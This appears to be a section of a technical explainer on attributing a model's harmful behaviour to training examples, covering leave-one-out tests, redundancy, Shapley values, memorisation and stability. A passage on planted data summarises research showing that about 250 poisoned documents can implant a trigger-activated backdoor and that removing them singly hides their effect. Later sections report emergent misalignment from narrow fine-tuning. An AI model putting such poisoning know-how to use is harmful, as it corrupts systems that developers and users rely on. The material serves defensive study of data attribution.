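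A full comparison therefore needs a curve showing how often the best possible test would miss a real difference at each false-alarm rate. Panda and colleagues argue that, because training consists of so many similar steps, this curve approaches a standard shape described by a single number, μ. Telling the two kinds of run apart is then as hard as telling apart two bell curves that each have a standard deviation of 1 and have centres μ apart.

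If the rates follow a bell curve, removing one harmful example from the training data of the chatbot with a 4% rate gives a μ of about 0.015 in size. A test on one run, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would detect the removal 5.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. Removing all 500 harmful examples gives a μ of 8, and the test would almost always detect the removal.

The single number can't represent the second suspect example, whose effect is large but rare. If a harmful behaviour appears fully in some runs and not at all in others, the standard shape may fit poorly.

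Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so Panda and colleagues developed a shortcut, f-INE, that works from the checkpoints of a training run. At each checkpoint, it compares the gradient of a test question with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the example under study and one that doesn't. It then uses the spread of these comparisons in place of the spread between separate runs. This makes the method practical, but it never trains a model without the example, so its score doesn't directly measure the leave-one-out effect.

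Researchers tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. They added 50 instructions with replies biased against Joe Biden to a standard fine-tuning dataset and, for a second test, 50 with replies biased against abortion. The biased data raised the share of negative answers to test questions by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. For Biden, f-INE ranked over 60% of the planted instructions in the top 20% of training examples. LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities over checkpoints, ranked 44% of them in its top 20%, and a random ranking would place 20% there.

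The f-INE scores also varied 64% less across three training runs, on average over the whole dataset. But a consistent score can still be inaccurate. In the MNIST experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, one gradient-based score was highly consistent across starting weights (mean p-value 0.003), even though the real effects of removing training examples were not.

f-INE was better than LESS at finding the planted instructions, which is useful for cleaning a dataset. But the researchers did not remove the instructions one at a time and retrain, so the test doesn't show that any one of them changed the model's opinions. All 50 biased instructions were on the same subject, and the model's opinions might have changed just as much with any one of them removed.

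## When several examples could each have produced the behaviour

If 50 training examples teach a model the same thing, removing one leaves 49 others to teach it. Because of this redundancy, the leave-one-out effect can be exactly zero for every example, even though the examples together fully determine the output. An investigator can detect a small effect with precise enough measurement, or an effect hidden by training noise with enough runs, but neither method helps when the effect is zero.

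### Eight training examples with no individual effect

Suppose a chatbot chooses its reply to a prompt by a vote among the five training examples nearest to that prompt (K = 5). It gives a harmful reply only if harmful votes outnumber harmless ones, so a tie produces a harmless reply. The training set has eight examples, of which the six nearest to the prompt are harmful and the other two are harmless. The behaviour measure is the number of harmful votes divided by five.

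With all eight examples, the vote is 5–0 and the measure is 1. If the investigator removes one of the five voters, the sixth harmful example takes its place and the vote is still 5–0. Removing any of the three examples that didn't vote also changes nothing, so all eight leave-one-out effects are zero. Wu and colleagues give the general rule that removing a voter from such a vote changes the measure only if the example that replaces it has a different label.

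Removing several harmful examples together does change the vote:

| Harmful examples removed | Vote (harmful–harmless) | Behaviour measure | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 5–0 | 1 | Harmful |
| 2 | 4–1 | 0.8 | Harmful |
| 3 | 3–2 | 0.6 | Harmful |
| 4 | 2–2 | 0.4 | Harmless |
| 6 | 0–2 | 0 | Harmless |

This learner involves no randomness, so the zeros are exact and more runs would not change them. The scores here add up to none of the group's effect, whereas the tiny scores of the 500 harmful examples in the 10,000-example learner added up to 95% of that group's effect.

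Removing each of the 28 pairs in turn would reveal the redundancy, because removing any two harmful examples lowers the measure by 0.2. But if ten harmful examples were near the prompt, the vote would stay at 5–0 until six were removed.

### Tests of causation

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Leave-one-out retraining applies this but-for test to training data. The test is known to fail when each of several causes would have been enough on its own. If two people start separate fires and either fire alone would have destroyed a house, neither person counts as a cause under the test, yet few would conclude that nobody caused the damage.

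The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") for such cases. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary member of some set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome. In the chatbot case, any three harmful examples are enough for a harmful reply, whichever of the other five are present, because they outvote the two harmless ones. Two harmful examples are not enough, because the harmless ones can tie with them. Every harmful example belongs to such a set of three, so all six pass the test, while the two harmless examples fail it.

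*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the NESS test with a definition based on structural equations, which describe how each part of a situation depends on the others. These equations can be used to check whether an event would have mattered in slightly different circumstances. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use this idea to define an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the event decisive. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

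For the chatbot, removing three harmful examples makes the vote 3–2, and removing a fourth then makes the reply harmless. So k is 3, and each harmful example has a responsibility of 1/4.

| Test | Result for each harmful example | What an investigator can assert |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Fails | The reply would have been harmful without this example |
| NESS | Passes | This example belongs to a set that was enough for the harmful reply, and the set needed it |
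| Degree of responsibility | 1/4 | This example would have been decisive if three other harmful ones had been absent |

The six responsibilities add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of the blame. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed at the time. Suppose someone who posted one of the harmful examples thought it equally likely that the post would be decisive (a responsibility of 1) or one of six (a responsibility of 1/4). Their degree of blame would be the average, 0.625.

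The results also depend on how detailed the description of the case is. The sixth harmful example never voted, but it gets the same 1/4 as the five that did, because the calculation is based only on which examples are present. If the description also included which examples voted, we could treat the sixth as an unused backup. In a neural network, it is much harder to tell which examples were in use and which were spare.

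### Shapley and Banzhaf values

The Shapley value avoids the zeros because it also averages over smaller training sets, where an example's substitutes may be missing. Equivalently, one can add the examples one at a time, record how much each raises the measure, and average over all possible orders.

For nearest-neighbour votes, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, found a formula that gives the exact values. It starts with the example furthest from the prompt, which here is harmless and has a value of 0. Moving towards the prompt, each example has the same value as the one behind it unless their labels differ. When a harmful example at position i follows a harmless one, the value rises by

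(1/K) · min(K, i)/i

The two harmless examples therefore both have a value of 0. At position 6 the value rises by (1/5) × (5/6) = 1/6, and it stays at 1/6 for the other five harmful examples. The value is 1/6 because a harmful example adds one vote out of five unless the other five harmful examples have all arrived before it, which happens in one sixth of the possible orders. The six values add up to 1, the measure for the full training set.

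Under this rule for sharing credit, each harmful example therefore accounts for a sixth of the harmful votes. That share doesn't predict what removing any particular example or group would do.

An example's value also depends on how the measure treats training sets that nobody used. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, object to dividing by five when fewer than five examples are left. They divide by the number of voters instead, and give an empty training set a measure of 1/2, the accuracy of a random guess. Under their version, each harmful example has a value of 0.15 and each harmless one −0.20. The chatbot, its data and its reply are unchanged, but the harmless examples go from having no effect to having the scores largest in magnitude. Wang and Jia found that their version detected mislabelled examples better on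 most of their datasets.

The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle for most models. Calculating exact Shapley values requires training on every possible subset of the examples. Eight examples have 256 subsets, and for the 5,900 career-advice examples the number of subsets has 1,777 digits. Nearest-neighbour votes are an exception because calculating their exact values only requires sorting the examples by distance. Jia and colleagues ran their methods on up to ten million examples.

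For other models, researchers usually sample random orders. Wu and colleagues found this manageable for up to about 1,000 examples with simple models, but not beyond. Under a standard guarantee, for example, estimating all 5,900 career-advice values to within 0.01 with 95% confidence would take about 250,000 random orders, each with 5,900 training runs. Even then, the permitted error would be over a hundred times the average example's share of the rise in misaligned replies, about 0.00007.

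*A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (Ghorbani, Kim and Zou, 2020) points out that an example's Shapley value can change a great deal when the rest of the dataset changes. With ten harmful examples near the prompt instead of six, each would be worth 1/10 instead of 1/6. The paper proposes averaging an example's value over many datasets drawn from the same source.

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every subset equal weight, as if a coin toss decided whether to include each of the other examples. In the chatbot case, a harmful example adds one vote out of five unless all five other harmful examples are present, which happens one time in 32. Its value is therefore (1/5) × (31/32), or about 0.19. The six values add up to 1.16, which is more than the total effect, so they can't be used directly as shares of it.

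Banzhaf values make better use of each training run. An investigator can train on random subsets and use the same runs to compare, for every example, the average result with and without it. But nearly all subsets of a large dataset contain about half its examples, so a common kind of example will still have plenty of substitutes. With 30 harmful examples near the prompt, each would have a Shapley value of 1/30 but a Banzhaf value of only about 0.00001, hardly more useful than a leave-one-out effect of zero.

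### Searching for the smallest set

An investigator can also look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal changes the outcome, as Yang and colleagues did for film reviews. For the chatbot, that set contains four harmful examples, and any four of the six will do, which gives 15 such sets. Finding one of them is therefore no reason to single out its members, since the other two harmful examples could have been in it instead. Each harmful example's degree of responsibility is one divided by the size of the set, or one quarter.

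Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a method of this kind to find how few observations would have to be dropped to overturn a conclusion in economics. An exact search is rarely possible. Checking every way of dropping four observations out of 400 would take more than a billion analyses, or over 33 years at one second each.

Their shortcut sorts the observations by what is essentially an influence-function estimate, then adds up the estimates, starting with the largest, until the predicted change is large enough to overturn the conclusion. They then repeat the analysis once without those observations. If the conclusion changes, this proves that it depended on that set, however rough the approximation was. If it doesn't change, another set of the same size might still overturn it.

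In a study of microcredit in Mexico, the method found one observation out of 16,500 that determined whether the average effect on household profit was positive or negative. Some conclusions in other studies held after 5% or even 10% of the data was removed. Broderick and colleagues also show that collecting more data doesn't fix this sensitivity to removing a small share of the data. This is consistent with uniform stability, because removing 1% of a larger dataset removes more examples, which offsets the tighter limit on each example's effect.

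The shortcut is least reliable when many examples are redundant. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene activity, notes that the approximation works best for small sets. This is not a concern there, because a conclusion that only a large set could overturn is robust enough for the paper's purposes. But someone investigating harmful behaviour still has to explain it when many interchangeable examples support it. For the chatbot, every individual score is zero, so adding them up predicts no change, however many examples are removed.

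### Why single scores can mispredict a group's effect

The same problem occurs in learners that respond smoothly to their data. Suppose a learner predicts the average label of its training set, which contains 100 identical harmful examples labelled 1 and five harmless ones labelled 0. The prediction is 100/105, or 0.952. Removing one harmful example lowers it to 99/104, a change of 0.00046, because the other 99 keep it high. Multiplying that change by 100 gives 0.046, but removing all 100 examples lowers the prediction by 0.952, about 21 times as much.

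Influence functions estimate a group's effect by adding up the estimates for its individual examples. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how accurate these sums are for simple classifiers on five datasets. For each dataset they formed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. To make the test hard, they built many of the groups from similar or highly influential examples. They then removed each group in turn and retrained the classifier.

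The sums were usually too small, sometimes much too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Koh and colleagues were surprised by this and could not fully explain it. They also constructed cases in which the expected relationship does not hold.

A wrong ranking is most likely when some groups are much more redundant than others. For example, a group with no duplicates might have scores that add up to 0.1 and a true effect of 0.1. Ranking by summed scores would put this group above the 100 identical examples, although removing the identical examples has over nine times the effect.

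Adding up scores also makes it harder to choose which examples to inspect, because near-duplicates get similar scores and can fill the top of the list. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, instead score whole sets by how much more uncertain the model would be about its answer without them. Finding the best set is intractable in general, so they build one up an example at a time, using a related score under which a second copy adds little. Their calculation of uncertainty doesn't use the training labels, so it can identify examples that make the model more certain of its answer, but can't show whether they make a harmful answer more likely.

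### Varying redundancy in a controlled corpus

In their October 2026 study of invented facts, Yu and colleagues varied the number of differently worded documents teaching each fact from one to 50. The facts were about 50 made-up functions, each of which always returns the same made-up answer. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model about a function and checked how well each attribution method found the documents describing it. If N documents described the function, the score was the share of them among the method's top N results. Random ranking would score 0.02.

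| Documents per fact | TRAK | EK-FAC | EK-FAC with new scoring | Passes over each document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 200 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 7 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 4 |

The new scoring uses the log-odds loss and only the highest-scoring tokens. Its perfect results show that a method can find the relevant documents despite redundancy. Much of TRAK's decline seems to come from how heavily it compresses gradients. The version in the table reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers, and a version that kept about 127,000 fell only from 0.97 to 0.51.

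The new scoring did worse on a harder task, where the model learned rules for sending objects to one of two queues. EK-FAC scored 0.87 with five documents per rule, 0.20 with 30 and 0.41 with 50.

As redundancy increased across the rows of the table, the model also saw each document fewer times. The researchers kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact but only four times when there were 50. Some of the decline may therefore reflect the model learning less from each document.

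The benchmark also tests whether a method can find documents, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing them. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing only one might change very little, so a score near zero for that document could be correct as an estimate of that effect.

Even a complete list of the examples that state a fact can omit examples the model relies on. Yu and colleagues also removed all 11,522 training examples that annotators had linked to the 50 facts in their removal test on real facts. Accuracy fell by only 9 percentage points, from an average of 86%. Removing the same number of examples chosen by EK-FAC lowered it by 46 points, though only 28% of the linked examples were among them. Part of that drop was broader damage, since accuracy on other facts of the same kinds fell by 14 points. Still, the model had evidently learned much of what it needed from examples that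 don't state the facts.

### Choosing what to remove together

Group removal needs only one retraining per group, plus repeats to average out training noise, but someone has to choose the groups, and that choice can change the result even when the model and its training examples stay the same. Suppose all six harmful examples in the chatbot case came from one website. Removing that website's examples makes the reply harmless, so the website passes the but-for test. If two websites had supplied three examples each, removing either set would leave a 3–2 vote for the harmful reply, and neither website would pass. If one had supplied four and the other two, only the website that supplied four would pass.

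A cluster of near-duplicates is a natural group to remove when an investigator wants to test whether some piece of content mattered. *SCARV* (2026), a study of how to rank examples in repetitive datasets, looks for clusters by shared distinctive words, by similar sentence representations and by overlapping sequences of letters. It describes the results as approximate. If a cluster misses a paraphrase, the paraphrase can have the same effect after the cluster is removed, and the content will seem not to have mattered. If a cluster is too broad, removing it also removes unrelated material. The investigator can check for both errors by trying wider and narrower clusters, and by removing random groups of the same size for comparison.

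Grouping by source makes more sense for decisions about a website or contributor, such as whether to exclude or pay them. A source's size may be a poor guide to its effect. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid workers, Koh and colleagues found no correlation between how many examples a worker contributed and that worker's estimated influence. Jia and colleagues extended their Shapley method to contributors with several examples each, but the exact calculation becomes much slower, taking on the order of 10¹⁵ operations with 1,000 contributors and K = 5.

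The choice of unit can also affect who gets credit. Suppose the contributor of one of the six harmful examples submits five more copies of it, and the chatbot's reply doesn't change. If each example has its own Shapley value, the contributor's share rises from 1/6 to 6/11. Treating each contributor as a unit makes the share 1/2, and merging the copies first returns it to 1/6. A scheme that pays for each example separately would therefore reward people for submitting duplicates.

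An investigator should choose the unit of attribution before seeing any scores, because the choice can determine the result. A single example is a sensible unit when nothing else in the training set could have produced the same behaviour.

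## When one example does matter: rare cases, memorisation and poisoned data

Suppose the chatbot that takes a vote among nearby training examples uses only the nearest one (K = 1). If the nearest example to a prompt is harmful and the next nearest is harmless, removing the nearest makes the reply harmless but leaves the replies to almost all other prompts unchanged. A learner can therefore be very stable on average even when one of its replies depends entirely on one example.

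### Average-case and worst-case stability

*Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) defines both kinds of stability. Let f(x) be the model's prediction at a test point x, and f₋ᵢ(x) the prediction after retraining without example i, using the same random seed. The probabilities below are over the random choices made in training.

- **Worst-case (ε, δ)-stability:** for every training set, every test point and every i, P(│f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x)│ > ε) ≤ δ.
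- **Average-case (ε, δ)-stability:** for every training set and every test point, the average of that probability over all n examples is at most δ.

If training involves no randomness, the probability that a given example has an effect larger than ε is either 0 or 1. Worst-case stability with δ below 1 then rules out such effects, but average-case stability allows up to δn examples to have them. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, ten examples could each change a prediction completely.

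Average-case stability also allows every training example to decide the answer to its own question, because it only requires that few examples matter to any given question. This happens in the learner that stores its training answers in a table.

Nearest-neighbour rules show the gap. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that removing one of n training examples changes the prediction at a new point with probability at most k/n, because only the k nearest examples affect the prediction. With k = 5 and n = 10,000, that is 0.05%. The rules lack useful uniform stability because of these rare exceptions. One removal can change the prediction completely when k = 1, or the share of votes by up to a fifth when k = 5, however large the training set.

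### Leverage

Linear regression shows what makes an example decisive. Let y be a training example's label, ŷ the model's prediction for that example after ordinary least-squares training on all the data, and ŷ₋ the prediction after training without it. Then

ŷ = (1 − h)·ŷ₋ + h·y

The number h, between 0 and 1, is the example's leverage, the weight of its label in the model's prediction for that example. For a line through the origin, it equals the example's share of the total curvature, so the outlier in the five-point regression has a leverage of 25/55, or 0.455. The other four points predict 10 at x = 5, and the outlier's label is 1.2, so the full model predicts 0.545 × 10 + 0.455 × 1.2 = 6. The outlier therefore lowers its own prediction by 4, from 10 to 6. The point at x = 1 has a leverage of 0.018 and moves its own prediction by only 0.015.

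Leverage depends on how unusual the input is, not on the label. An example with high leverage has no effect if its label matches what a model trained on the other examples would predict. The leverages in a training set add up to the number of weights in the model, so with ten weights and 10,000 examples the average is 0.001. A few examples can still have leverage close to 1.

The extreme case is a feature that only one example has, such as a rare name. No other example affects that feature's weight, w. Suppose the example's label is 1 and the rest of the model predicts 0 for it. With a penalty λw², training minimises (w − 1)²/n + λw², which gives

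w = 1/(1 + λn)

Without a penalty, w is 1 and the model reproduces the label exactly. With λn = 1, w is 0.5, and with λn = 100, it is about 0.01. Removing the example makes w 0. A strong penalty therefore prevents the model from depending on this example, as the uniform-stability theorem requires, but it does so by stopping the model from learning information found only in this example.

### Why accurate learners memorise some examples

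Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that this cost can be large. He defines the memorisation of a training example's label as

P(correct on z after training on S) − P(correct on z after training on S∖z)

Memorisation is the leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed, when the behaviour measured is the chance of classifying the removed example correctly. Averaged over examples and training sets, it equals training accuracy minus test accuracy. A classifier that scores 100% on its training data and 70% on new data therefore has an average memorisation of about 0.3.

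Feldman models each class as a mixture of subgroups. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species seen from many angles. A few subgroups are common, but the long tail of rare ones makes up a substantial share of the data. A training set will contain exactly one example of many subgroups. If the learner can't infer such a subgroup's label from the other data, it can classify that subgroup correctly only by memorising the single example.

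Memorising the only example of a subgroup improves accuracy on future cases if the subgroup makes up about 1/n of all data, but gains nothing if the example is an outlier that will never recur. The learner has seen only one example in either case and can't tell the two apart, so the most accurate policy is to memorise both. The same reasoning covers some mislabelled examples, as long as the observed label is still the learner's best guess.

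Feldman calculates how much error a learner adds by not fitting rare examples when subgroups follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subgroups and n = 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that fits none of these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of roughly 15%.

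The argument depends on rare subgroups being hard to predict from common ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. Feldman does cite some supporting evidence from differential privacy, which limits memorisation. Private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, but from 92.8% to 82.7% on a more varied set of house numbers. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

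### Measuring memorisation in image classifiers

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets of the data, which avoided retraining millions of times to test examples one by one. As with Banzhaf values, they could reuse the same runs for every example, comparing the models that had trained on it with those that had not.

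In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images were a mix of unusual cases, ambiguous ones and labelling mistakes.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for test images that depended on a memorised training image of the same class. They counted a pair if including the training image in the training set raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

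| Dataset | Test images with such a dependence | Share of test set | Dependent on just one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images therefore relied on a single training image. Removing all the influential CIFAR-100 training images reduced accuracy on the 888 dependent test images from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. The strongest effects, above 0.4, almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

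These scores can exceed the leave-one-out effect on the full training set. Suppose an image has one exact duplicate, and either copy is enough for the model to learn the label. Removing one copy from the full set changes nothing. But 30% of the models trained without that copy also lacked the other, so the image would score 0.3.

The researchers also tried a shortcut, retraining only the network's last layer. They found 38 training images with memorisation above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, including those left out when retraining the last layer. An investigator who removes an example and retrains only the last layer could therefore miss most of its effect.

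### Memorisation in language models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the same approach to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each of three datasets of about two million documents, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of the data. A document's score was the share of its tokens that models trained on it predicted correctly, minus the share for models trained without it.

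In a collection of news articles, a soup recipe scored 0.58, while near-identical reports on new stock options scored about 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39), as one would expect if the copies are redundant.

Single training documents had almost no effect on the model's accuracy on most test articles. Most of the exceptions shared text with a training document. One training article raised accuracy on an identical article by 38 percentage points, and another, about a hockey match, raised accuracy on a differently worded report of the same match by 7 points. Highly memorised documents did not always influence other texts, since many of them were badly formatted or unlike anything in the test set.

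The models trained for 60 passes over their data and began to overfit after about five, so these scores probably overstate what a model would memorise in one pass. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) measured the influence of every training example on every other in a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters. It cautions that measuring only an example's effect on itself can miss memorisation when near-duplicates are present. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models trained on random halves of the data are enough for an unbiased but noisy estimate of memorisation.

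Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single exposure directly. They trained 32 copies of GPT2-small from scratch. In 24 of them, they replaced one row of one training batch, out of about 2.4 million rows in the run, with text containing a 194-token passage. The other eight served as matched comparisons. The exposed models learned the passage from that one exposure and then gradually lost it.

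The replacement still changed the weights substantially, and by the end of training the distance between matched models had reached 44% of the distance between models trained with different seeds. But the barrier between matched models, which measures how far apart two solutions are in terms of loss, was at most 3% of the barrier between seeds. One row can therefore move a model's weights a long way without leaving much trace of its content. The exposure came early, at step 200 of 9,536, and the effect of a later one would have had less time to fade.

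Repetition makes memorisation much stronger. *How2Everything* (2026) describes an experiment in which Olmo 3 7B saw some documents up to ten times late in training. Its perplexity on them fell from 10.4 with no exposures to 1.4 with ten, which means that the typical probability it gave the correct next token rose from about 10% to 71%. Its score for writing the procedures described in those documents rose only modestly. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, cites experiments suggesting that true memorisation requires more than trivial repetition.

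Removing a single example is therefore most informative when a model repeats a phone number or fact found in only one document, or answers a prompt that few training examples resemble. Even then, the investigator has to look for other copies first. Removal is least informative for behaviour that many training examples support, such as a model's tone or its general willingness to comply with requests. Many examples can also support the answer to a rare prompt if the model uses common patterns to produce it.

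### Planted data

Sometimes people deliberately add rare data to a training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied documents planted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

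Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents an attacker needs to poison a model stayed nearly constant, at about 250, whatever the size of the model or dataset. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker needs to control some percentage of the training data. The largest dataset in the study was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the same number of documents made up a much smaller share of it. The number needed also stayed nearly constant in fine-tuning.

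The regression with a rare feature suggests one way this could happen. If k examples have the feature, all with the label 1, its weight becomes

w = k/(k + λn)

Ordinary examples don't have the feature, so they don't pull its weight back towards zero. Only the penalty does. With λn = 100:

| Examples with the feature | w | Change in w if one is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| 50 | 0.333 | −0.0045 |
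| 250 | 0.714 | −0.0008 |
| 1,000 | 0.909 | −0.0001 |

If the dataset grows tenfold and λ shrinks tenfold, the table stays the same, so the result depends on the number of examples rather than their share of the dataset. Share did matter for the learner with 500 harmful examples out of 10,000, because all its examples affected the same weight and adding harmless ones would have diluted the harmful ones. The regression shows only that the number of examples needed can stay constant as the dataset grows. That number would grow with the dataset if λ stayed fixed, and language models are far more complicated than this regression.

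Redundant examples can also have a large effect as a group even when each has little effect alone. Removing all 250 examples lowers w by 0.714, almost 900 times as much as removing one. Suppose the harmful behaviour appears whenever w is above 0.5. It would then persist after the removal of any 149 of the 250 examples and disappear with the 150th. Removing a single example would stop the behaviour only if the group had exactly 101 examples, the minimum needed to produce it.

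An investigator who removes documents one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of the documents in a planted set contributed to the behaviour, so removing them as a group is the better test. Attribution scores can still help find the set, as f-INE's scores did for the planted political instructions.

### Can an investigator test for stability?

Searching for a decisive example is pointless if the learner is stable enough, so it would be useful to know this in advance. Theory can establish stability for simple learners, but most modern ones are too complicated and have to be tested. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, studied tests that can run a learner on any data, any number of times, but have no access to its internals. The tests check for average stability, which means that removing a random training example changes the prediction at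 a random test point by more than ε with probability at most δ.

A simple test splits the available data into κ separate training sets of size n. For each set, it trains once with all the examples and once with one missing, then counts how often the prediction changes by more than ε. If the test may wrongly certify an unstable learner with probability at most α, its chance of certifying a stable one is at most

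α · [(1 − δ*)/(1 − δ)]^κ

Here δ* is the true probability of a large change. Kim and Barber proved that no other black-box test can beat this limit without assumptions about the learner or the data.

With α = δ = 0.1 and no more data than one training set (κ = 1), even a perfectly stable learner has only an 11% chance of passing the test. Raising that to 80% takes about 20 times as much data as the training set, which for the career-advice model would be roughly 118,000 examples from the same source. Passing would show only that large changes occur in at most 10% of cases, which is little help in judging the effect of one rare example. Lowering δ to one in 5,900 would take about 12,000 times as much data as the training set.

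Stability is hard to certify because a learner might behave well on every input the tester tries and break down on one it never tries. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends this limit to data with finitely many possible values and to testers with limited computing power. When data are scarce, certification essentially requires an exhaustive search of the possible inputs or labels. That is feasible when there are only a few categories but infeasible for text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ passages of 100 tokens.

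Despite these results, an investigator can still measure the effect of a particular suspected example by retraining the model repeatedly with and without it. One large effect is enough to disprove uniform stability with a small β, which can't be proved by any number of removals that have little effect.

Developers can also make a learner more stable by bagging, which means training many models on random samples of the data and averaging their predictions. Soloff and colleagues proved that this guarantees average-case stability for any learner whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. If each model trains on a random half of the data, and there are enough models to average out the sampling noise, the guarantee holds whenever

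δε² ≥ 1/(4(n − 1))

For a large training set, this means that at most about 1/(4ε²) examples can each change a given prediction by more than ε. This limit is 25 examples for a change of 0.1 and one for a change of 0.5, and it does not grow with the size of the training set.

Bagging can't give an equally strong guarantee in the worst case. Soloff and colleagues consider a learner that outputs 1 if a question was in its training set and 0 otherwise. If each bagged model is trained on a random half of the data, half of the models will have seen any given training question, and their average output for it will be 0.5. Removing that question from the data lowers the average to 0. Training each model on a smaller share of the data reduces the largest possible effect of removing one example to that share, but usually makes the models less accurate.

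The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 training examples, the theory requires about 4,800 models to ensure that no more than 2% of the examples can change a prediction by more than 0.1. Training that many large language models is unrealistic, and the guarantee would apply to the average of the bagged models, not to the single model whose behaviour prompted the investigation. For a small learner, however, an investigator can reuse the bagged models. Each was trained on a random half of the data, so the investigator can make Feldman and Zhang's comparison between models trained with and without a suspect example, without training any more models.

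## What happened when researchers removed the examples blamed for harmful behaviour

Researchers usually remove the training examples they suspect of causing a language model's harmful behaviour as a group. They score every example by its suspected influence on the behaviour, remove the highest-scoring ones, and retrain the model. They then compare it with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random, because training on less data can weaken a behaviour regardless of which examples are removed.

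If the behaviour drops much further than in the random comparison, the behaviour depended on the removed group. The drop could still come from one example or from thousands that each contributed a little. If the behaviour doesn't drop, the group probably contains no decisive example, although the effects of different examples could cancel out.

### Emergent misalignment with a known source

Many of these experiments concern emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning models on insecure code. Masud and Parvez note in *TAME* (2026) that presenting the same code in an educational context largely prevented the misbehaviour, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain it.

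Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' replies to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. After fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects, at most 0.42% were, so the harmful advice as a whole was clearly responsible.

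Rosser and Lee, in their July 2026 post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested whether scoring methods can find such data. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 documents of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then scored all 12,000 documents in four ways:

- **EK-FAC** estimates each document's influence from gradients and curvature.
- **The activation method** checks whether fine-tuning changed the model's internal activations on a document in the same way as on prompts that trigger the behaviour.
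- **The probe** is a simple classifier, trained on activations, that separates text showing the behaviour from text that doesn't.
- **The judge** is a second language model that reads each document and rates it.

For each method, they removed the 6,000 highest-scoring documents and retrained:

| How they chose the 6,000 documents | Finance documents removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
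| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source labels | 6,000 | 0% |

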